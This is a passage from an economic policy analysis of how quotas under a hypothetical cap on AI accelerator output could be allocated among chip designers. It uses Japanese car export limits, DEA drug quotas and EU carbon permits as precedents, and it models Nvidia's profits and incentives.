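The three largest companies held 76 percent of the quota in 1984 but received only 40 percent of the additional cars allowed under the increase. The Los Angeles Times article *GM, Chrysler to Get at Least One-Third of Increased Exports* reported that MITI aimed to give Toyota and Nissan just enough cars to restock their American dealers.

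MITI was also responding to pressure from American customers. General Motors owned part of Isuzu and Suzuki, Chrysler owned part of Mitsubishi, and both sold these companies' small cars through their own dealers. GM was importing about 46,500 a year and planned to increase that to as many as 280,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan's Trade Barriers Stir Congress to Anger*. GM's chairman cabled a protest to the Japanese prime minister. Of the 272,000 extra cars that MITI gave the five smaller companies, about 157,000 were for GM and Chrysler. If governments divided accelerators by negotiation, large buyers would probably lobby the same way for whichever designer supplied them.

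The total grew by 450,000 cars in 1985, so no carmaker's quota shrank, which presumably made the redistribution easier. The total still fell short of the more than 2.7 million cars that the companies wanted to ship that year, according to a MITI study reported by Los Angeles Times (1985). In 1986 the ministry froze both the total and the existing quotas, which disappointed the smaller companies. Daihatsu, which fared worst, had no quota because it had never exported cars to the United States, and it had to give up its plan to start.

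Because MITI set each carmaker's share, the companies had a reason to build good relations with its officials, and the yearly talks increased the ministry's power over one of Japan's most successful industries.

The restraint also changed what the companies made and where they made it. MITI limited the number of cars, so each company could earn more by sending larger and more powerful ones. Atsumi cites studies by Robert Feenstra that found this shift in data from 1979 to 1985. Toyota promoted its profitable Celica and pushed sales of pickup trucks, which the limit on passenger cars did not cover.

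Honda sold 508,000 cars in the United States in 1984 on an export quota of 372,000, and most of the difference came from its new plant in Ohio. By 1993 Japanese companies were building more cars in America than they shipped there. Counting accelerators in H100-equivalents would prevent firms from getting around a cap by making each chip more powerful, but if the cap omitted a country with advanced chip factories, firms could still move production there.

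### Controlled drugs: new quotas every year

The DEA recalculates quotas annually for drugs in the two most tightly controlled legal categories, which include morphine and oxycodone. Its rules are in part 1303 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The DEA first sets an aggregate production quota for each drug, based on recent sales, stocks and expected demand. Each registered manufacturer then applies for an individual quota. In simplified form, the formula is

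individual quota = expected sales next year + permitted stock − stock already held.

The DEA would give a quota of 85 kilograms to a manufacturer that expects to sell 100, may keep 40 in stock and already has 55. It can also adjust the quota for other factors, such as production problems. Because the DEA subtracts existing stock, a company can't earn a larger quota by making more than it sells this year, and would get a smaller one next year.

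The formula has no fixed base period, so a growing manufacturer is not tied to its old share. It also needs no separate reserve for newcomers, because the DEA estimates a newcomer's sales for the coming year and applies much the same calculation. The newcomer must be registered and persuade the agency that it will find customers.

Manufacturers have complained more about delay than about the formula. The Government Accountability Office found in 2015 that the DEA had missed its own deadlines every year from 2001 to 2014, and some manufacturers blamed late quotas for drug shortages. A late decision could harm chip designers at least as much, because they have to order memory and packaging well in advance.

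A larger problem is that the DEA sets its total to meet the country's estimated legitimate needs, so in principle the quota covers what manufacturers can properly sell. But a cap on accelerator output would deliberately be set below demand. Because every designer would want to fill its quota, last year's output would mostly match last year's quotas, and recalculating shares from it would leave them almost unchanged. A designer's share would shrink only if it failed to use its quota, so it might make chips it could not easily sell to avoid losing quota in later years.

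Regulators could let firms' shares change by basing quotas on orders instead of output, but orders are easy to inflate. Suppose designers have orders for 100 units in all, including 5 for AMD, and the cap is 70. AMD's quota is then 3.5 units. If its customers double their orders to 10 and nobody else reacts, total orders rise to 105 and AMD's quota rises to 6.7. Once everyone doubles their orders, all the quotas return to where they were, and the orders no longer reflect what buyers want. Regulators could count only orders backed by large, nonrefundable deposits. That would work less well for companies that design chips for their own use, such as Google and Amazon, because they would be paying the deposit partly to themselves.

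### Carbon permits: free shares and a reserve

The EU's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, caps carbon dioxide emissions rather than output. A factory or power station must hand in one allowance for each tonne it emits. At first governments gave away nearly all the allowances, mostly in proportion to past emissions. Power companies raised electricity prices to reflect the value of allowances they had received free. From 2013, after years of complaints about these windfall profits, the EU made most power stations buy their allowances.

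Manufacturers still receive many of theirs free, under a formula that looks at past production instead of past emissions:

free allowances = benchmark × past output × share given free.

The benchmark is an emissions rate per tonne of product, originally based on the cleanest tenth of plants in the EU. Two cement works with the same past output get the same number of allowances even if one polluted twice as much. If regulators divided accelerators according to past output and measured that output by the memory or wafers designers used, they would reward designs that needed more memory or wafers for the same computing power.

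When manufacturers' claims add up to more than the amount available, the EU scales them down by the same percentage. Several companies challenged that percentage. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice declared it invalid because of the data used to calculate it, but left the formula in place.

For 2013 to 2020, the EU reserved 5 percent of all allowances for new plants and large expansions, but used part of this reserve to fund clean-energy projects. New and expanding plants claimed well under half of the rest. They could apply under the same benchmarks as other plants, so newcomers did better than under MITI, which set aside nothing that Daihatsu could apply for.

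Manufacturers did find ways to protect their free allowances. In those years a plant lost half of its allowances if its output fell below half of its base-period level, so a company with two underused cement plants could keep both allocations by running each just above that threshold. The economist Frédéric Branger and his colleagues found in 2015 that cement companies had shifted production between plants in this way. Since 2021 the EU has adjusted a plant's free allowances once its average output moves more than 15 percent from the base level, which brings the system closer to an updated split. Extra output can then earn a plant more allowances later, so the rule acts as a subsidy for production.

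### Seventy units instead of a hundred

To compare the rules for accelerators, suppose the five largest designers would make 100 units of computing power without a cap, and a cap allows 70. Each designer's share of the 100 units is a rough estimate of its share in the last quarter of 2025, leaving out smaller designers. The 10 percent reserve and 40 percent ceiling in the table are illustrations, since nobody has proposed either number.

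| Designer | Output without a cap | Historical split | Historical split with 10% reserve | 40% share ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 65.5 | 45.9 | 41.3 | 28.0 |
| Google | 21.6 | 15.1 | 13.6 | 26.4 |
| AMD | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| Amazon | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| Huawei | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Newcomers | – | – | 7.0 | – |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

(Columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

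Under the historical split, every designer makes 30 percent less. Each designer's allocation depends heavily on the base period. AMD would get 8.4 units instead of 3.5 if regulators used shares from the third quarter of 2024, when it had 12 percent of the total. An updated split would start from the most recent figures. A designer whose share jumped from 14 to 22 percent from one quarter to the next would get either 9.8 or 15.4 units, depending on which quarter regulators used.

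Designers that expected a historical split would want to raise their output before the base period closed. If a designer makes one more unit while the base period is still open, its quota rises by about

(cap ÷ total output in the base period) × (1 − its share of that output).

With a cap of 70 and a base-period total of 100, one more unit of output in the base period would give AMD about two-thirds of a unit of quota for every year the cap lasted. It would give Nvidia only a quarter of a unit a year, because most of the added quota would come out of Nvidia's own allocation. Over five years, AMD would gain more than three units, which could make it worthwhile to produce chips at a loss.

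Shortages of memory and packaging would limit how much any designer could produce. But designers could get more H100-equivalents from the same supplies by favouring chips with a high peak speed and little memory, such as Google's v6e.

The EPA avoided this problem with HFCs by choosing a base period that ended a year before Congress passed the law. That would be harder with accelerators, because a base period ending a year before the cap would miss much of the industry's growth. Using each company's three best years would not help much, because in an industry growing this fast those are nearly always the last three.

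The reserve of 7 units is slightly more than AMD and Amazon together receive under the historical split, though it is small compared with Nvidia's quota. Nvidia gives up 4.6 of those units and AMD about a third of a unit. A reserve of 5 percent, the EU's original proportion, would be 3.5 units, and one using the EPA's proportion would be about 2.

Some of the likely applicants are also far larger than the start-ups that governments usually create reserves for. OpenAI or Meta could probably use all 7 units if regulators counted them as newcomers. A per-company limit like the EPA's would leave room for others, though regulators would have to stop established designers from applying through subsidiaries. Regulators would also have to decide what to do with unclaimed quota. If it lapsed, the world would make fewer chips than the cap allowed, and if it went back to the established designers, they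 would gain whenever newcomers failed.

A 40 percent ceiling changes the result much more. Nvidia could make 28 units, 57 percent less than without a cap. Its rivals would divide the other 42 in proportion to their past output, and each could make about 22 percent more than before, even though world output fell by 30 percent. With a cap of 70, any ceiling below about 51 percent would let Nvidia's rivals expand.

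A ceiling below about 39 percent would restrict Google too. At 35 percent, Google and Nvidia would get 24.5 units each and AMD would get 8.2, well above the 5 it made before. AMD and Google would therefore both benefit from a ceiling on Nvidia, but AMD would want it set lower than Google would.

Nvidia's rivals might not be able to use all the quota they received under a ceiling. Google would have to find customers or data-centre space for nearly 5 more units than it makes now. Huawei has trouble buying enough high-bandwidth memory under American export controls, so some of its 3.6 units might go unused unless it could transfer them. Regulators could return unused quota to Nvidia, which would bring output back up to the cap but weaken the ceiling.

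Governments could also redistribute only increases in the cap, as MITI did in 1985. They could start with the historical split, hold Nvidia at 45.9 units, and give every later increase to its rivals. If the cap rose from 70 to 80, Nvidia's share would fall from 66 percent to 57, and its rivals together would have 34.1 units, almost as much as they made without a cap.

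## When does a designer earn more under a cap?

A designer that makes 30 percent fewer chips under a cap can still earn more, because scarcity raises the price of each chip. It earns more if its share of the quota is above its break-even share, the share at which it would earn the same with or without the cap. The break-even share depends on how far the price rises and what a chip costs to make.

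Suppose that without a cap a designer sells q units of computing power at a price of p₀. Each unit costs c to make, so its profit is q(p₀ − c). A cap then limits the whole industry to Q units, and the price rises to p₁. A designer with quota share s may sell sQ units, for a profit of sQ(p₁ − c). It earns more under the cap if

s > q(p₀ − c) ÷ [Q(p₁ − c)].

The right-hand side is the break-even share. Everything in it except the new price, p₁, is fairly easy to estimate. That price depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. At an elasticity of 1, buyers' total spending stays the same whatever the price. If the elasticity is higher, total spending falls as the price rises, and if it is lower, total spending rises. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies the same threshold to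 AI services, where a price cut raises total spending only if the elasticity is above 1.

If the elasticity is the same at every price, then

p₁ = p₀ × (output without a cap ÷ Q)^(1 ÷ elasticity).

### Nvidia's break-even share

In the earlier example, the industry would make 100 units without a cap, and the cap allows 70. If the price without a cap is 100 and the unit cost is 30, Nvidia earns 70 on each of the 65.5 units it would sell without a cap, for a profit of 4,585.

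With an elasticity of 1, the cap raises the price to 142.9. Nvidia then earns 112.9 on each unit, so it can match its profit from before the cap by selling 40.6 units, or 58 percent of the capped total. If the total were divided by historical share, Nvidia would get 65.5 percent and its profit would rise by 13 percent. If 10 percent were first reserved for newcomers, it would get 59 percent and earn about as much as it did before the cap.

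With an elasticity of 2, the price rises only to 119.5 and Nvidia earns 89.5 on each unit. It then needs 73 percent of the capped total to earn as much as it would without a cap, and the same historical split would cut its profit by a tenth.

| Price elasticity | Price under the cap | Nvidia's break-even share | Change in Nvidia's profit under a historical split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 204.1 | 38% | +74% |
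| 1 | 142.9 | 58% | +13% |
| 1.5 | 126.8 | 68% | −3% |
| 2 | 119.5 | 73% | −10% |
| 3 | 112.6 | 79% | −17% |

Nvidia's gain turns into a loss at an elasticity of about 1.36. The unit cost of 30 is close to Nvidia's real costs. International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15%* gives Nvidia's gross margin as 74.7 percent in the quarter to 26 July 2026, which implies a cost of about 25 for every 100 of revenue. At that cost, the break-even shares would be 59 and 74 percent.

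### Low-margin sellers gain first

Under a historical split, the company with the highest margin does worst in a shortage.

Every designer cuts its output by the same 30 percent, so whether it earns more depends on its costs, not its size. With a demand elasticity of 2, the higher price makes up for part of the lost volume, and each designer's revenue falls by about 16 percent. Its production costs fall by 30 percent. A designer therefore earns more only if its production costs were above about 54 percent of its revenue before the cap.

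| Unit cost | Profit per 1 unit sold without a cap | Profit on the 0.7 units sold under the cap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 62.7 | −10% |
| 60 | 40 | 41.7 | +4% |
| 80 | 20 | 27.7 | +38% |

(Elasticity of 2.)

A cap is more likely to raise a designer's profit if its margins are low, because it loses less profit on each chip it no longer makes, and the same price rise is larger compared with what it used to earn per chip. If the elasticity of demand is 1, designers earn more whatever their margins, because their revenue doesn't change and they save the cost of making the missing chips.

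### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes one price for a unit of computing power, but actual prices differ widely. By Epoch AI's prices, AMD's MI300X costs 38 percent as much per H100-equivalent as Nvidia's H100. The effect of a shortage on that gap depends on why the gap exists. Suppose a rival's chip sells for 38 and costs 20 to make, and the price of Nvidia's chip rises from 100 to 119.5. If buyers pay less for the rival's chip because it does proportionally less useful work, its price also rises by 19.5 percent, to 45.4, and the rival's profit hardly changes under a historical split. If they pay less because switching software costs them a fixed amount per chip, its price rises by the full 19.5, to 57.5, and the rival's profit rises by almost half.

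Fixed costs don't affect whether a designer earns more under a cap, because it spends the same on research and chip design either way. Orders that it can't cancel, however, can reduce its gain from the cap. Under a historical split, Nvidia makes 19.7 fewer units. If it had already committed to pay half the cost of those units, it would lose about half of its first-year gain at an elasticity of 1.

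The designer also has to charge the higher price. If Nvidia kept its price at 100, perhaps to keep customers loyal or to avoid political trouble, its profit would fall by 30 percent, and the scarcity rent would go to whoever obtained the chips and rented them out. For companies such as Google that design chips for their own use, the price is what a chip from an outside supplier would cost.

### Measured against what a designer expects to sell

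So far q has meant current sales. In an industry growing this fast, a designer would compare the cap with the sales it expects to make without one.

If a single company expects to outgrow its rivals, its break-even share rises in proportion to q. A designer that sells 5 of the 100 units, with the same unit cost, breaks even at 4.4 percent of the capped total if the elasticity is 1. A historical split gives it 5 percent, so it gains slightly. If it expected to double its sales to 10 units at its rivals' expense, its break-even share would be 8.9 percent, and the same split would leave it worse off. AMD's expected growth raises this problem.

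When demand for all chips grows, the capped price also rises, which by itself lowers Nvidia's break-even share. Suppose that without a cap the industry would make 250 units next year at a price of 100 and Nvidia would keep its 65.5 percent share, while the cap stays at 70 units. With an elasticity of 2, Nvidia's break-even share rises from 73 percent to 103 percent, so Nvidia would earn less under the cap even if it received the entire quota. With an elasticity of 1.5, the break-even share rises from 68 percent to 80 percent. But with an elasticity of 1, it falls from 58 percent to 50 percent, because the capped price reaches 357.

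That last case requires buyers to spend two and a half times as much as they do now on 30 percent fewer chips, which seems unlikely. Growth therefore probably raises the break-even share for most designers, though not necessarily. A cap that rose in step with demand would avoid the problem. If it allowed 175 of the 250 units, Nvidia's break-even shares would again be 58 and 73 percent.

Whether a company gains or loses under a cap can depend on the comparison. With an elasticity of 2, a fixed cap of 70 and a historical split, Nvidia would earn about 7,290 next year, which is 59 percent more than it earns now but 36 percent less than it would have earned without the cap. Its shareholders would presumably care about the second figure, because the price they paid for their shares included expected growth.

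### Have chipmakers already restricted supply?

Sastry and colleagues doubt that a cap would raise chipmakers' profits, though they accept that limits on supply can do so in theory and that producers often lobby for them for this reason. They argue that AI chipmaking is so concentrated that companies already have substantial power over prices, so a further restriction would probably lower their profits. They also point out that a government would choose the cap to slow AI, and that level might not suit the chipmakers.

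For a single seller the first argument is correct. A monopolist earns most when it sets

price = unit cost × elasticity ÷ (elasticity − 1).

With a unit cost of 30, that formula gives a price of 100 if the elasticity is about 1.43. Any binding cap then reduces the monopolist's profit, because the monopolist had already chosen the most profitable output. But a cap of 70 would reduce that profit by less than 2 percent, since the higher price makes up for nearly all the lost volume.

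But Nvidia has rivals, and companies that compete on quantity tend to produce more than would be best for them as a group. Suppose the elasticity is 1 and a designer with 5 of the 100 units makes one more. The price falls from 100 to 99. The designer earns 69 on the new unit and loses 5 on its existing ones, for a net gain of 64. The other designers lose 94 from the lower price. Together they are all 30 worse off, because the extra unit cost 30 to make and added nothing to total revenue. Even Nvidia would gain about 4 by making one more unit, while its rivals would lose 34. Each company therefore has a reason to expand, although all of them would earn more if output shrank. A cap would hold output down for them, whereas an agreement among themselves to do so could break antitrust law.

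One weakness of this reply is that designers can't make another chip whenever they like. Packaging and memory have limited output for most of the past two years, and the large cloud companies still reported shortages in mid-2026. Alphabet's Sundar Pichai said "we continue to be supply constrained", and Amazon's Andy Jassy expected demand to exceed capacity through 2027, in remarks collected by the investor Tunguz. Some of that shortage may be of electricity or buildings, but where chips are short, competition can't raise output until TSMC and the memory makers expand.

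A supply limit also undermines Sastry and colleagues' argument. If the bottleneck determines how many chips exist, the designers didn't choose today's output to maximize profit, and it could be above or below the level that would maximize their joint profit. In the example, a slight cut would raise their joint profit if the elasticity is below 1.43 and reduce it if the elasticity is higher. For a cut to 70, the threshold is 1.36.

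A cap would not have to be very close to the chipmakers' ideal level to raise their profit. At an elasticity of 1.2, their joint profit is highest with a cap of about 49 units, but they would earn more than they do now under any cap between 19 and 100. At an elasticity of 2, no cap would help them. Whether chipmakers gain from a cap therefore depends more on how buyers respond to price than on how concentrated the industry is.

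### How much do buyers respond to price?

The closest published estimate is for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and that AI companies bill business customers for. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy the same model from several hosting companies. They compared each host's daily price changes with the number of tokens it sold, and found a short-run price elasticity of demand just above 1.

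The figure is probably lower for the market as a whole. A customer can escape one host's price rise by moving to another, but a chip shortage would raise costs for every host. Demirer and colleagues think price cuts are unlikely to increase total spending in the short run. They also warn that they could not fully separate the effect of prices on demand from the effect of demand on prices.

The elasticity of demand for tokens has to be adjusted before it can be applied to accelerators, partly because chips are only one of the costs of running a model. If chips were half the cost, a 10 percent rise in their price would raise the cost of a token by 5 percent, and the elasticity of demand for chips would be about half that for tokens.

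The chips that companies already own, however, make a designer less likely to gain from a cap, because they keep running when new output is capped. If output has grown 2.5-fold every year, chips from earlier years add up to about two-thirds of this year's production. In the example, buyers would then have 167 units of computing power without a cap and 137 with one, a cut of 18 percent instead of 30. With an elasticity of 1 for computing power as a whole, the price would rise by 22 percent, as if demand for new chips had an elasticity of 1.8. Nvidia's profit would fall by 8 percent under a historical split. It would rise only if the elasticity for computing power were below about 0.76.

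That calculation covers a single year, but chips last for several. Buyers who expected the shortage to get worse as old chips wore out would pay more for new ones now. But over several years, buyers would also have more time to find ways to use fewer chips. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* models companies adopting more complicated AI agents, which use more tokens per task, as tokens become cheaper. If chips became more expensive, some of those companies could presumably go back to simpler agents.

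More recent spending data are hard to interpret. *Elastic Expectations* (Flight 2026), a note from the trading firm Citadel Securities, reports that token prices fell by 40 percent between the end of June and mid-August. In July, AI spending per employee rose by 49 percent among the heaviest-spending 1 percent of firms and by 9 percent at the median firm. Flight sees tentative evidence that demand is elastic, since spending rose while prices fell. But adoption was growing anyway, and the figures don't show how much spending would have risen at the old prices.

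The spending figures come from the payments company Ramp. Its chief economist, Ara Khazarian, was less impressed, telling Fortune (2026) in September that falling prices had not caused a surge in demand for the best models and that tokens were starting to be priced like a commodity.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in early 2026, on-demand rental capacity was sold out for every type of GPU and customers refused to give up the ones they were renting despite price increases. That suggests a low elasticity of demand over a few months, though customers who feared they would never get the chips back had a reason to keep them at almost any price.

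*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes independent developers as very sensitive to price and companies that have built AI into their products as much less so, although it gives no measurements. If that is right, the price-sensitive buyers would drop out first as the price rose, and each further cut in supply would raise the price by more than the one before.

This evidence doesn't establish whether the elasticity of demand for new accelerators is above or below 1.36. The token estimate and the rental shortage suggest it is low, which would make a historical split profitable for Nvidia. The existing stock of chips suggests it is higher, at least at first. A designer deciding whether to support a cap would have its own order books and a better idea of what its customers would pay.

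### The share-price fall of September 2026

Stock prices may reflect investors' judgments about what a slowdown would do to profits. On Monday 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower AI development, Nvidia closed 3.4 percent lower, according to Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026). AMD fell 4 percent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Arm, Marvell and Applied Materials lost between 7.1 and 9.7 percent, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026).

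Shares in some of the largest chip buyers rose during the morning. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Alphabet gained almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 and Meta 1.4, while Amazon fell by 1.6. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if AI progress slowed, the cloud companies could stop building data centres and profit from those they already had. Chipmakers would then lose the orders for new data centres.

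Luria was describing a fall in demand, which the data-centre curbs that investors feared in November would also cause. Under an output cap, Nvidia would also sell fewer chips, but at a higher price, and Alphabet and Microsoft would pay more for any they bought. Investors who expected a cap and thought demand was inelastic might well have bought Nvidia's shares that day.

Investors also disagreed about whether anything would change. Luria said the AI companies were not really slowing down until they announced a halt to training. The Los Angeles Times article *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) quoted a SemiAnalysis analyst who expected no material slowdown. A 3.4 percent fall could mean investors saw a 10 percent chance of Nvidia losing a third of its value, or a 50 percent chance of it losing 7 percent.

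Other news was bad for shares too. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5 percent for the first time since 2023, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week, according to The Business Times' *US stocks*. Chip shares are volatile anyway. The main semiconductor index was down about 6 percent in early trading on 14 September, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026). It had also fallen 6.3 percent on 1 July, more than two months before the call, according to Axios' *Why AI and semiconductor stocks stumbled* (2026).

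AMD's loss did not last. Its shares were at about $516 before the call, based on figures in International Business Times' *AMD Stock Sinks 5.94% to $485.46*, and at $607 two weeks later, even after a fall that day, according to NDTV Profit's *Intel, SanDisk, AMD, Western Digital Slump Up To 6%*. Ries's study of Japanese carmakers is a better guide to how investors might treat a cap, because the news in that case was about a limit on supply. The carmakers' shares rose after that news.

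## Would Nvidia support quotas based on past sales?

Nvidia has taken no known position on an output cap, so any answer has to rely on its incentives and past conduct. Quotas based on past sales would give it about two-thirds of the capped total. Its best reason to accept them is that it may lose that share without them. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimates that Nvidia's share of leading AI developers' future computing deals has fallen to 39 percent, compared with more than 80 percent over 2023–2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. He thinks the developers are turning to their own chips and to competing suppliers. His estimate excludes Nvidia's many smaller customers, so its share of total output will probably fall less.

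### A guaranteed two-thirds

In the earlier example, where a cap cuts output from 100 units to 70, Nvidia's break-even share of the capped total was 58 percent at an elasticity of 1 and 73 percent at an elasticity of 2. Both figures assume that Nvidia would keep 65.5 percent of the market without a cap. If it expected to slip to 50 percent, it would break even with 44 percent of the capped total at the lower elasticity and 56 percent at the higher one. A split based on past sales would then raise its profit by 48 percent and 17 percent, respectively. Even at an elasticity of 2, Nvidia would gain from such a split if it expected its share without a cap to fall below about 59 percent.

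The split would also stop rivals from growing at Nvidia's expense. Google could not order more TPUs to meet strong demand, and cloud companies without enough quota would depend more on Nvidia. Nvidia already chooses its customers to some extent. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* describes a CNBC report that Nvidia, before Washington tightened its rules in November 2026, said it would not supply companies that rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms.

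If a cap pushed up GPU rents, Nvidia would also earn more from some chips it had already sold. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Nvidia has $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) that give it a share of their rental revenue above a guaranteed minimum.

### Filling a quota with the most profitable chips

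A designer with a fixed quota would want to spend it on the products that earn most per unit of quota. Which products those are depends on what the regulator counts. Suppose Nvidia sold three accelerators, with these invented figures:

| Chip | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Profit per chip | Profit per H100-equivalent | Profit per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 24 | $7,000 | $14,000 | $292 |
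| Large | 2.5 | 192 | $30,000 | $12,000 | $156 |
| Memory-heavy | 1 | 144 | $21,000 | $21,000 | $146 |

With a quota of 1,000 chips, Nvidia would earn $30 million from the large chip, compared with $21 million from the memory-heavy chip and $7 million from the small one.

Under a quota of 1,000 H100-equivalents, Nvidia could make only 400 large chips, because each uses 2.5 H100-equivalents, for a profit of $12 million. It could instead make 2,000 small chips and earn $14 million, or 1,000 memory-heavy chips and earn $21 million. The large chip, previously the best choice, is now the worst. A quota counted in gigabytes of memory would favour the small chip.

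Nvidia would make several products, because the price of each would fall as it sold more. It would shift production until the last unit of quota earned about the same in every product line. But a quota in H100-equivalents would give Nvidia a reason to add more of whatever H100-equivalents don't measure, such as memory.

Nvidia could also sell more equipment other than accelerators, much as Toyota sold more pickup trucks when Japan limited exports of passenger cars. It makes networking equipment and general-purpose processors (CPUs), and its finance chief, Colette Kress, expects CPU revenue to more than double in the financial year ending in January 2028. A buyer who could get only a few accelerators might pay for better equipment to go with them.

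### What Nvidia would give up

Nvidia has a lot to lose because its current business is so profitable. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. That total was about twice the $57.0 billion that Nvidia (2025) reported for the same quarter a year earlier. The gross margin was 74.8 percent, so every $100 of lost sales would cost Nvidia about $75 of gross profit. To earn the same gross profit from 30 percent fewer chips, Nvidia would have to raise prices by 32 percent, while a designer with a 50 percent margin would have to raise them by only 21 percent.

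Those higher prices might take a while to arrive. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs to honour orders it took at older prices, and it expects its margin to fall to 71 or 72 percent in the following quarter. It plans to revise its prices in the next financial year. If a cap began while many of these orders were outstanding, Nvidia would immediately sell fewer chips but could charge more only on new orders.

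Nvidia has also signed supply contracts in expectation of growth. By October it had committed to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier, mainly because of long-term memory contracts. Of the $390 billion, $203 billion falls in the financial year ending in January 2028, when Nvidia expects revenue to grow by 75 percent. If a cap cut its planned output by 30 percent and its needs fell in proportion, it would not need about $61 billion of the supplies it had committed to buy for that year. That is nearly four-fifths of the quarter's operating profit, which Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) gives as $77.5 billion. Nvidia could store some of the memory or try to resell it, but its rivals would have surplus memory too.

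These contracts already protect Nvidia from competition by tying up memory that its rivals need. Quotas based on past sales would offer similar protection, but the government would control them, so Nvidia may well prefer the contracts, which it pays for and controls itself.

A cap that stayed fixed while demand grew would be much less attractive to Nvidia. If demand grew 2.5-fold with an elasticity of 2, as in the earlier example, quotas based on past sales would leave Nvidia better off only if its share would fall below about 42 percent without a cap. Cembalest's 39 percent is lower, but it describes deals with a few developers, not Nvidia's whole market.

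Nvidia also has to worry about losing its largest customers. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the October quarter, more than half the total, and several of them design their own accelerators. Under a historical split they couldn't quickly replace Nvidia's chips with their own, because their quotas would be too small. But they could use the years of shortage to improve their designs and software, then switch when the cap ended or governments reset the shares. A newcomer reserve would let customers such as OpenAI start replacing Nvidia's chips sooner. An analyst asked on Nvidia's earnings call whether it would accept lower margins to protect its share against customers' chips, and Kress largely sidestepped the question.

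The government could also protect Nvidia's share at first and cut it later, as Japan's trade ministry did to Toyota and Nissan in 1985. If regulators raised the cap from 70 to 80 units and gave all of the increase to Nvidia's rivals, Nvidia would sell as many units as before but at a lower price. At an elasticity of 1, its profit would fall from 13 percent above its level without a cap to 5 percent below it.

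The government might also ask for a share of the revenue. In August 2025 the White House announced that Nvidia would get licences to export its H20 chip to China in return for 15 percent of its revenue from those sales, according to Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*. A 15 percent charge on sales made under a quota would turn the same 13 percent gain into a loss of about 9 percent.

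### Its record on limits

Nvidia has opposed most of the government limits on its sales so far. The limit closest to a quota system was the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, which would have capped how much AI computing power most countries could import from the United States. Nvidia said the administration was trying to rig market outcomes and stifle competition, and that the rule would squander America's technological lead. The government never enforced the rule, and the Commerce Department formally rescinded it in November 2026, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports.

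Later in 2025 Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, a Senate proposal to make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other restricted countries. The company said that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill would restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied President Trump to loosen limits on sales to China, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* reports that in July 2026 Nvidia warned that a bill to stop Chinese companies from renting its chips in overseas data centres, the Remote Access Security Act, could have "a material impact on our business".

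This record is limited evidence of how Nvidia would respond to an output cap, because a company could sensibly fight export limits and accept a worldwide cap. An export limit takes away some of Nvidia's customers and gives it nothing in return. Chinese buyers can turn to Huawei, whose output the American rule does not restrict, and Nvidia has no protected share of any other market. A worldwide cap would restrict Huawei and Google along with Nvidia and would push prices up.

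Export limits also cost Nvidia less when chips are scarce. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule that requires a licence for overseas data centres to give Chinese companies access to more than roughly 750 H100s' worth of computing power. About two weeks later, Kress said new export controls would not change the 75 percent growth forecast, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*. Cloud providers that had planned to serve Chinese customers were mostly finding other customers, and demand still exceeded supply. Under an output cap, Nvidia could probably sell its whole quota without China, so it would have less reason to fight export limits.

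Nvidia's objection to the Diffusion Rule is more relevant, because a quota would determine market outcomes far more directly than that rule did. Nvidia would probably oppose a formal proposal for a cap at first. If the cap looked likely to pass, Nvidia might start arguing for quotas based on past sales, since the alternative could be a split that favoured its rivals.

### A company under scrutiny

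Nvidia would enter such a negotiation with a weakened reputation in Congress. Jensen Huang resigned as CEO on 12 November 2026 after reports of his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at an Nvidia customer under investigation for smuggling chips to China. The board reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump had lobbied for his return. It said it had received input from senior levels of the US government and was confident that reinstating him posed no national security risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO following unanimous vote by company board*.

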